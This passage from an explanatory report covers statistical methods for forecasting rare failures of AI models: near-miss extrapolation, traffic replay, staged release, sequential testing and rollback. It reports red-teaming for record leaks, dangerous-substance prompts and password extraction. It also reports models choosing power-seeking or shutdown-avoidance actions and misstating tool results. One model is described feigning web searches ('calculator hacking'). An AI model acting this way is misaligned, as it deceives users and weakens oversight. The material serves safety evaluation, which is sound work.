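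The calculation relies on the trend staying straight over a wide range. When extrapolating from a rate of 12% to one in 100,000, a 10% error in the slope changes the answer by a factor of about 2.6. Reichherzer and colleagues acknowledge that an early version of their extrapolation came close to the right answer partly by luck.

ALE can also reweight the same failures by importance sampling. This was more accurate than extrapolation for short pieces of code, where the failure takes only one form. Longer functions can fail in several ways. The failure-prone model did not always reproduce all of them, and reweighting sometimes produced large errors that extrapolation avoided. Both versions need the full token probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models, so developers can use them more easily than customers can.

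### Why red-teaming does not measure frequency

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately look for inputs that make a system fail. Like importance sampling, red-teaming concentrates on cases likely to go wrong. But Yang and colleagues point out that finding an input that causes a failure does not show how often the failure occurs.

Importance sampling chooses each test with a known probability, so testers can divide by that probability when they weight the results. A red-teamer follows hunches, reuses tricks that worked and drops those that did not, so nobody knows what Q was and the results cannot be weighted. If one team finds 30 prompts that produce bad advice and another finds 60, the second team may have had more time or better ideas. These counts do not show how many claimants will get bad advice. They also do not show which of two versions of the assistant is safer, unless the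 teams searched both in the same way.

A search that finds no failures is just as hard to interpret. If 1,000 red-team attempts produce no failures, the rule of three cannot be used to bound the failure rate in ordinary use, because the attempts were not a random sample of ordinary use.

However, whether a failure is possible can matter more than how often it occurs. If one prompt reliably makes the assistant reveal another claimant's records, the office should fix that failure before release, however rarely ordinary users would type the prompt. Anyone who learns the prompt can reuse it and share it, so its frequency in past traffic is a poor predictor of future use.

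Red-teaming can also identify groups for a stratified sample. If a tester finds that the assistant gives bad advice to claimants who are close to a deadline, the office can count the conversations that involve such claimants. It can then draw test cases at random from that group, including cases easier than the tester's prompt.

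## Forecasting unseen failures from near misses

The methods so far all rely on counting failures, either in the model itself or in a version that fails more often. Near misses provide evidence even when the model doesn't fail. A prompt that the assistant handled correctly may still have had a one-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, and testers can rank prompts by how large that chance was. Jones and colleagues use the ranking to forecast how a model will behave on far more prompts than anyone has tested. Forecasting also avoids the need to deliberately produce many severe failures, which can be dangerous even during a test, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

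### From test prompts to a straight line

Suppose the office worries that the assistant might reveal another claimant's records. It draws 1,000 representative messages and estimates each one's per-prompt failure probability, q. No answer in the test reveals such records, but ten messages have a q of at least 0.0001, and the highest q is 0.001. The office wants to predict the highest q among 100,000 messages.

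Jones and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Convert each q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q). A higher score means a more likely failure.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 counts as about one in 1,000, the next as two in 1,000, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rarity. If S is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the line is ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
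4. Extend the line to a rarity of one in n, which gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the score back into a probability, q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

Scores can take any value, but they always convert back to a probability between 0 and 1. A line fitted to the logarithm of q itself would eventually predict probabilities above 1.

To keep the arithmetic short, the example below uses two points instead of ten:

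| Rarity of the prompt | Score ψ | Failure probability q | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.0056 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | −1.07 | 0.054 | Forecast |

The score rises by 0.29 with each tenfold increase in rarity, which multiplies the logarithm of q by three quarters. So q goes from 10^−4 to 10^−3, then to 10^−2.25 and 10^−1.69. The office has never seen a message with a q above 0.001, but should expect one with a q of about 0.02 among 100,000 messages.

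Small measurement errors grow the further the line extends. If the riskiest message really had a q of 0.002, the forecast for one in 100,000 would be 0.06 instead of 0.02. If it had a q of 0.0005, the forecast would be 0.006. Using ten points makes the line less sensitive to any one of them, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which prompts happen to be in the test.

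### Why the line might be straight

In their plain-language summary, Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. This works only if the pattern continues. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect that it will.

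Its central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Take n independent draws from some distribution and keep only the highest. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value, suitably rescaled, follows one of just three distributions as n grows. Distributions with heavy tails, in which extreme values are relatively common, lead to the Fréchet distribution. Many distributions with a hard upper limit lead to the Weibull. Lighter tails, including those of the normal and exponential distributions, lead to the Gumbel, for which the chance that the highest value is at most x is

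F(x) = e^(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the location and β the spread. The chance of exceeding x is 1 − F(x). When x is large, ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is very nearly ε. So

ln(chance of exceeding x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β

which is a straight line in x. The original scores need not follow a Gumbel distribution themselves for this to hold in their tail, as long as their maximum tends towards one.

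The theorem does not show that a model's scores belong to the Gumbel group, or that 1,000 prompts are enough to reach the straight part. Jones and colleagues support choosing the Gumbel group with an analogy to training. When developers train larger models, the logarithm of the models' average error tends to change steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used. Like training, picking the worst of n prompts is a kind of search, so they suggest that its result might improve with n in a similar way. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but researchers have to check its forecasts to know whether it works.

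### Three different forecasts

The same line can answer three questions, and the answers can look very different.

The **worst-prompt risk** is the highest q among n prompts. In the example, it is about 0.02 for 100,000 messages. It matters most when someone can exploit a failure.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts whose q exceeds a chosen threshold, which they call the behaviour frequency. The office can read this share from the point where the line crosses the threshold. About one message in 26,000 would have a q above 0.01. About one in 100 billion would cause a failure more than half the time, although a forecast that far from the data deserves little trust.

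The **aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n prompts gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

Jones and colleagues estimate it by drawing simulated prompts, using the measured values of q for ordinary prompts and the line for rarer ones. In the example, the riskiest 1% of messages alone would create a 42% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 conversations, and a chance above 99% in a million. Reporting only the worst prompt's 2% would badly understate the risk to the public.

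### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues used requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers removed any that already contained the key information. They then randomly divided the prompts into small test sets and large sets that represented deployment, and checked each forecast against the large set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

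Test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts were used to forecast the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from the comparison method, a log-normal fit, were too low 72% of the time. That method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast for extreme ones.

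The table converts the average errors, which Jones and colleagues give in powers of ten, into factors:

| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Any failure (1,000 test prompts) | 19-fold | 330-fold |

If the average error was 47-fold and 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Many of these misses involved tiny probabilities, because the main tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence. The average absolute errors were below 0.02. Still, a developer with a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of the accurate ones.

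Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the average error of the worst-prompt forecasts by a factor of nearly five, but barely improved the log-normal fit. When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result.

A separate set of tests used 100,000 system prompts that assigned Claude 3.5 Sonnet a job and a personality. Multiple-choice questions then offered it actions such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The advantage was smaller when no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most needed. In those cases, the forecast was off by 0.14 and the log-normal fit by 0.18. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice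 questions may not match what it does in open-ended use.

Forecasts can also help red-teamers decide how to spend a fixed budget. In one experiment, the choice was between generating many attacks with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one. The forecast identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

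All of these tests divide one pool of prompts at random, so the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution. The helpline's prompts may not, because people who want other claimants' records will change their messages once they learn what the assistant refuses. The tests also stopped at deployments about a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but checking that directly would be too expensive.

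### Measuring the near misses

To use the method, the office needs to measure q for its riskiest prompts, and measuring a very small q takes many answers. If q is 0.0001, the office needs about 30,000 answers to a single prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling many answers by choosing a target sentence in advance and calculating its probability from the model's token probabilities. But a fixed sentence captures only one of the many ways to reveal the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 or 500 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a keyword. Their worst-prompt forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They ran this test only on substances for which every q in a sample of 100 prompts was below 0.5, because those are the cases where a developer would want a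 forecast.

Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used to estimate q from about 500 answers, covers any answer that the grader considers harmful. They suggest that their estimates could improve Jones and colleagues' forecasts. They also made a simpler prediction of their own, which does not need a straight line. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a q of at most τ, the chance that n new prompts include at least one above τ is

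1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if one test prompt in 1,000 has a q above 0.01, then 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt, and 5,000 have a 99% chance.

Angell and colleagues checked this on their 25 paraphrases of each harmful request, 7,725 in all. They used a random 30% as the test set to predict the worst q in the other 70%, and report that the predictions were reliable at several thresholds. This task is much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the set being predicted was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. If the split was by individual paraphrase, nearly every request would also have had some of its wordings in the test set. The result would then support predictions about new wordings of familiar requests, but provide little evidence about new requests. The formula also gives a zero chance of exceeding any threshold above the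 highest q in the test set, which is the range the straight line is meant to cover.

### Where the forecast goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum examined the straight-line forecast mathematically and split its error into parts:

forecast score − actual worst score ≈ rank term + curvature term − missing-kind term

**The rank term** comes from not knowing how rare the test messages are. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 messages as a one-in-1,000 message. Because of chance, its true rarity could differ, but it would fall between one in 330 and one in 20,000 in nine tests out of ten. Only the size of this noise differs between models.

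It also tends to make forecasts too high. The riskiest test prompt is, on average, further out in the tail than the method assumes, so the fitted line rises too fast. Suppose the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times the size of the test. On average, the method then forecasts the worst prompt expected from 4.6 times as many prompts as the deployment will contain. In the helpline example, that would roughly double the forecast q. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum show how to correct the average, but no correction removes the noise.

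The forecast assumes that scores rise along a straight line as prompts get rarer. It is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line, and too low if they rise faster. A test set can contain too few extreme prompts to show which way the tail bends.

The missing-kind term, which Schwarzer and Niekum call the occupancy term, can only make the forecast too low. Suppose one message in 10,000 mentions a shared address, and the assistant always reveals the other resident's records in reply. A test of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of including no such message. The line then describes only the other messages, and the office forecasts a worst q of about 0.02 among 100,000 messages, but about ten of those would mention a shared address and fail every time.

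The forecast in this example is badly wrong even though the test and real messages come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues assume. Near misses are useful only if the prompts that nearly fail resemble the ones that do fail. Schwarzer and Niekum observe that if common prompts carry little information about rare ones, no forecaster can succeed using common prompts alone.

Forecasts also become less accurate when the test prompts differ from real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different tails. In one of their experiments, taking the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks raised the average squared error from 3.1 to 13.8.

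### Eleven models on real prompts

To test the forecast outside constructed examples, Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They took prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that each of eleven models would begin its reply with an offensive word. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The forecast probability for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven.

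In one illustration, Schwarzer and Niekum used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 for the smallest Qwen3 model. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the larger set had only eight times as many prompts. They chose this case because its error was large.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases. The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference. Their prompts came from one model following one set of instructions for each substance. WildChat's came from many people with different purposes, so they are more likely to include rare kinds of prompt. A helpline's messages are closer to WildChat's in this respect. But toxic prompts are not typical of ordinary use, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, so the result does not show how large the error would be for a benefits assistant.

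### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, then adjust the model to reduce

loss = Σ wⱼ × (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²

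The sum runs over the riskiest prompts in the large set. The weights w make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally.

A model could reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, raising the risk of the test prompts makes the forecast more accurate. This happened in a run that used one fixed split and no safeguard. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability on new prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses a new split at every step and ignores any adjustment to a prompt's score that would raise that prompt's risk.

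Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method in two main settings, both built to make the original forecast too low. In the first, a password game, a model with 600 million parameters had to keep a secret while users tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the 891 deployment prompts usually contained at least one. In the second, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps.

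| Method | Cut in squared error, password game | Cut in squared error, grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for accurate forecasts | 60-fold | 14-fold |
| Training directly for lower risk or better performance | Below 6-fold | 15-fold |
| Correcting the forecast afterwards, without changing the model | Below 6-fold | 6-fold |

Because these are squared errors, the typical error fell by a factor of about 8 in the password game and 4 on the grid. On the grid, training for forecasts did no better than ordinary training for performance, but it did better when each was followed by a correction, with a 52-fold improvement compared with 26-fold. In the password game, both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. The models trained for forecasts still answered nearly all of a set of ordinary prompts normally, while those trained directly for lower risk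 failed on many of them.

The comparison is sensitive to details of the forecast. An earlier version of the paper reported a 16-fold cut from direct training in the password game, because Schwarzer and Niekum had mistakenly used a slightly different formula for the rarity of the test prompts. The corrected figure is less than 6-fold.

Schwarzer and Niekum also developed a gentler version that changes the model as little as possible. It cut the squared error 4.4-fold in a harder password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic WildChat prompts, where forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. In each of the 40 sets, some individual prompts became riskier. The main method had done worse on WildChat. The models' replies broke down in its first runs there, which they link to applying the penalty for changing the model at the wrong point in the reply.

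Training against a measure of risk can also make it a worse measure. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have improved its score by revealing the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer replies from each of several models with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those the leak came only after the first token. The model trained for forecasts leaked it in none. If the replies were independent, the rule of three puts the upper bound on that model's leak rate at about one in 2,700 replies to such prompts. This result is reassuring about late leaks, but a different score could miss other failures, and finding those would take measurements that weren't used in training.

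The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, and they leave tests on the most capable models to future work. They also tested the trained models only on new examples of the kinds of prompt used in training. To train the assistant this way, the office would first need a large set of scored messages that already included the rare, dangerous kinds, and it could simply test the assistant on those messages. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the training to be most useful to a developer that has such a set and needs to make many later forecasts from small sets.

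## Replaying real traffic, releasing in stages and monitoring

Before replacing a released model, a developer can test the new one on past user conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this deployment simulation. The test then includes what real users have brought up, including things testers might not have thought of.

The benefits office had no conversations to replay before its pilot, but it could replay past conversations before every later update. The public helpline handles about 33,000 conversations a day. Replaying one day's traffic would have a 96% chance of showing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, without putting any claimant at risk.

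### How a replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit over the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Settle on a grader for each known kind, including any that the audit has just found, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
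5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

The new model answers only once in each conversation, so a replay cannot show how a claimant would have reacted to a different answer. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

The model also rarely classifies replayed conversations as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% for ordinary test sets.

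### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and retrospectively made similar forecasts for earlier releases.

They compared the replays with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of the comparable cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

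Those percentages are 12 and 7 out of 13 cases. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the tests recorded no failures for either model and so could not show a change. Without those three cases, the replays would score 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7. The replays' advantage therefore came partly from measuring a rare behaviour that the smaller tests never recorded.

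The forecasts of actual rates had a median error of 1.5-fold, but some were much worse. The table gives five of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
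| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicated was not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the replays did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer does not know in advance which rates will change this much, so it cannot rely on the replays only for those behaviours.

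The worst forecast was for the browser behaviour, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. The replay predicted that its rate would fall to about a sixth of the earlier level, but the rate tripled. If the forecast for the helpline's failures were wrong by the same factor, the office would expect 17 a month and get 352.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any systematic difference had to come from the replay software. They found that this software caused most of the largest errors, and they estimate that a perfect copy of the live system would have reduced GPT-5.4's worst error to about 2.5-fold. They have since corrected a mismatch that they suspect was the main cause.

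Copying the live system is harder when a model uses tools, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to forecast. So in a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a judging model mistook the replayed session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood then, past tool responses and read-only network services. Guessing would give about the same rate. To replay conversations with a helpline assistant that looks up claimants' records, testers would need a copy of those records from the day of each conversation.

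### Reasons for caution about the study

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved their software and registered new ones about six weeks later. The new forecasts came after the release, but the researchers had not yet looked at the results.

After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. Correcting them weakened the evidence that the replays forecast rates better than the difficult prompts did. The p-value for that advantage had been 0.006, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 0.6% of the time. It rose to 0.047 after the corrections, and for the forecasts actually made before release it was 0.13. They say that the final comparison should not count as confirmation.

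The study also covers only the slower "Thinking" models and users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's programming interface. An office that made the same exclusions would miss every claimant who uploads a tenancy agreement, and perhaps people who choose a temporary chat because their problem is sensitive.

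Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations, so the researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough for an outside auditor to clear a model for release.

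### The rarest failure the audit could find

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate. They derived the rate from the roughly 700,000 real conversations they audited after release. They assumed that the audit would find any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times, and that there would be at most ten new kinds.

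To keep the total chance of missing one at or below 5%, each kind can have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 conversations) ≤ 0.05/10

This requires an expected 20 cases, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. For a single kind of failure, 15.7 expected cases would be enough, as for the office that wanted to see ten examples. The threshold would then be 2.2 per 100,000.

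The audit found no new kind of failure. But a failure just below the threshold would still occur 29 times a month on the helpline, and about 86,000 times a day on a service handling 3 billion messages a day.

There is also little evidence for the assumption about the audit. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.1's release, the audit found calculator hacking, which the original tests had missed. But calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour they measured in any of the releases, and a rarer or subtler one might go unnoticed for longer. If the audit needed 50 cases to detect a new kind of failure, the threshold would rise to 10 per 100,000, which equals the helpline's rate of one in 10,000.

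Replays before release were smaller. The original assumptions also give a threshold of one in 10,000 for 200,000 conversations, about as many as the study took from GPT-5.2. Graders for known behaviours can count even a single case. For these behaviours, OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure rates below one in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a replay of a million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the usual formula, the chance is about 10%. They suggest sampling failure-prone cases more often and correcting for the oversampling. That would not help if the new model has abilities that the old conversations never used. For example, if the update lets the assistant submit applications for the first time, no past claimant will have asked it to do so.

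### Releasing in stages

A replay cannot show how people will use a new system, so some evidence has to come from real use. A staged release limits how many people are exposed while that evidence accumulates.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses airliners to explain staged release. A successful type of airliner may make 100 million flights or more, but perhaps only 1,000 test flights before certification. At first, regulators need only enough evidence to support flying a small fleet for six months. A safe record in those months then supports a larger fleet over the next six.

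By the rule of three, the N uses that follow n clean ones could bring up to about

3N/n expected failures

The table applies this to the helpline. The last two columns assume that the true rate is one in 10,000.

| Clean conversations so far | Next stage | Expected failures not ruled out | Expected failures at the true rate | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 39% |
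| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 1 | 63% |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 3 | 2 | 86% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 3 | 4 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 600 | 100 | Over 99.9% |

If each stage is as large as the whole clean record before it, that record still leaves room for up to three expected failures in the stage. If graders catch the bad advice and the office stops at once, probably only one or two people would receive it, instead of about 100 in the first month of a full release.

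The office can be more cautious by making each stage a third as large as the record so far, which limits the failures it could expect in that stage to at most one. It would then need 19 stages to build a clean record of a million conversations, compared with eight if it doubles the record each time.

Releasing in stages also takes time. If complaints arrive four weeks late, waiting for them after each of eight stages adds 32 weeks. If the office starts with English speakers, it learns little about the languages it adds at the end, even from a long clean record.

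### How far ahead a clean record reaches

The 3N/n formula uses no knowledge from before the pilot. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, add one piece of it, the probability P₀ that the system has no fault of the relevant kind. If the fault is present and causes a failure at rate q, the chance that the next N uses are clean after n clean ones is

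[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^(n + N)] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^n]

Nobody knows q, so Bishop and colleagues assume its least favourable value. If the office was 90% sure before the pilot that the assistant had no such fault, 5,000 clean conversations give at least a 94% chance that the next 25,000 will be clean. For the next million, that minimum is just over 90%, so the pilot adds almost nothing to what the office already believed.

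A clean record also covers less future time when use is growing. Suppose the office accepts the 94%, which covers five times as many conversations as it has already observed. At constant traffic, two clean months support another ten. If daily traffic has grown steadily from zero, total use rises with the square of time, and the record covers a further period √(5 + 1) − 1, or 1.45, times as long as the period so far. Two clean months support only about three more. If total use doubles every month, the record never covers more than about the next 2.6 months, however long it gets.

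The main difficulty is P₀, which requires believing that the failure may be impossible. This is plausible for a simple controller, but much less so for a language model that samples its words at random. Bishop and colleagues do not expect such confidence for driverless cars on public roads either, so they use a very low failure rate instead of zero, which gives nearly the same answer during a short early period.

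The calculation also assumes the system stays the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that carries some of a vehicle's record over to a modified version, if there are grounds to assume the change was an improvement. Updates to language models often make some behaviours worse, as the GPT-5.4 results show, so the office would need evidence that an update was an improvement.

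### Checking the results as they arrive

During a staged release, the office will want to look at the results every day. Ordinary statistical tests do not allow this, because their 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single look at a sample of fixed size. Each extra look raises the overall risk of a false alarm. An analyst who keeps looking will eventually get one, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

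They use a different kind of test, which works like a series of bets. The office starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is no higher than a tolerable p₀. It chooses a worse rate, p₁, that it wants to detect. After n conversations with k failures, the stake is

(p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − k)

If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The office can therefore check after every conversation and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, and its false-alarm rate will still be at most 5%.

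Suppose the office tolerates one severe failure in 100,000 conversations and wants to detect a rate of one in 10,000. Each failure multiplies the stake by ten, and each clean conversation reduces it by about 0.009%. Two failures in the first 17,800 conversations, or three in the first 43,400, would stop the release. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the rule stops the release after two to four failures on average.

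Reversing the two rates gives a rule for expanding the release. The office would need about 33,000 conversations without a failure to conclude that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and each failure along the way would add about 25,600. With one failure, the total is about 59,000, compared with 47,000 for a test whose size the office had fixed in advance. The rule requires the extra 12,000 conversations because it lets the office check the results at any time.

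A long clean record can make the stopping rule slow to react. After 100,000 clean conversations, the stake is so small that it would take six failures in quick succession to reach 20. If an update had just broken the assistant, the office would want to know sooner. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide the initial stake among bets that start at different times, so that some begin after the change.

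They mainly study a tester who keeps changing which cases to examine. Under their method, the tester can stop early after finding a weak group, but must finish a planned number of tests before declaring the system sound. Some of their experiments needed only about 20 observations to find a weak group. Those groups made up at least 5% of cases and failed often, so the figure does not apply to failures that occur once in 10,000 uses. They found that poorly targeted audits often passed systems that had a real weakness.

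Software companies already use tests of this kind in canary releases, which give a new version to a small random group while a comparison group keeps the old one. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) describe Netflix's system in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. The system compares whole distributions because a new version can make very long start-up delays more common without changing the average. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops similar tests for counts of logged errors.

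A canary release detects widespread faults quickly but is slow to show differences in the rate of rare ones. If the office sent 1% of its traffic to the new assistant, it would take almost two years to collect the 235,000 conversations needed to distinguish a rate of one severe failure in 10,000 from a rate of two in 10,000. The office would therefore have to examine each severe failure individually, without waiting for a statistical difference.

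### Reports and rollback

Limited use can reveal failures that no test was designed to find, as it did with the long-running model that OpenAI gave to some of its staff in 2026. OpenAI concludes that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests, and that they also need close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back.

Failures can also get past internal use. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding assistant worse in spring 2026. One was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning at every later turn, so the assistant seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's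 own staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

Users had been complaining, but Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible. It reversed the other two changes, and promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable.

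Users could notice these faults themselves, unlike a claimant whom the assistant wrongly turns away. The helpline therefore needs more than a feedback button. Staff could check a sample of cases in which the assistant told people not to apply, and advisers at other agencies could have a direct way to report bad advice.

Rollback also has to be quick. At full traffic, with a failure rate of one in 10,000, about three more claimants are wronged for each day of delay. The office should keep the previous version ready and decide beforehand who can switch back to it. If the previous version has the same fault, the office has to turn off the assistant or send the affected questions to an adviser.

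### When monitoring comes too late

One objection to monitoring is that it finds harm only after someone has suffered it. Early users of a staged release also bear a risk for the benefit of later ones, often without knowing it.

Monitoring can sometimes catch a failure before it does harm. Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading indicators, such as near misses or a car handing control back to its driver. On the helpline, the leading indicator is the bad advice itself. If staff find it within a few days and the deadline is a month away, they can phone the claimant, who can still apply. But Bishop and colleagues call the relation between leading indicators and actual safety a major open concern, and monitoring misses bad advice that no grader recognises.

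The objection is much harder to answer when harm is immediate or irreversible, as when a suicidal claimant receives a dangerous reply. Releasing in stages exposes fewer people, but the first failure can still harm a real person. To rule out more than 0.01 expected failures in the next stage, the office would need a record without failures 300 times as long as that stage, and at that pace it could never expand to the whole public. Evidence about such failures therefore has to come mostly from tests that expose nobody. Until the office has that evidence, a person should approve the assistant's answers in these cases before claimants see them.
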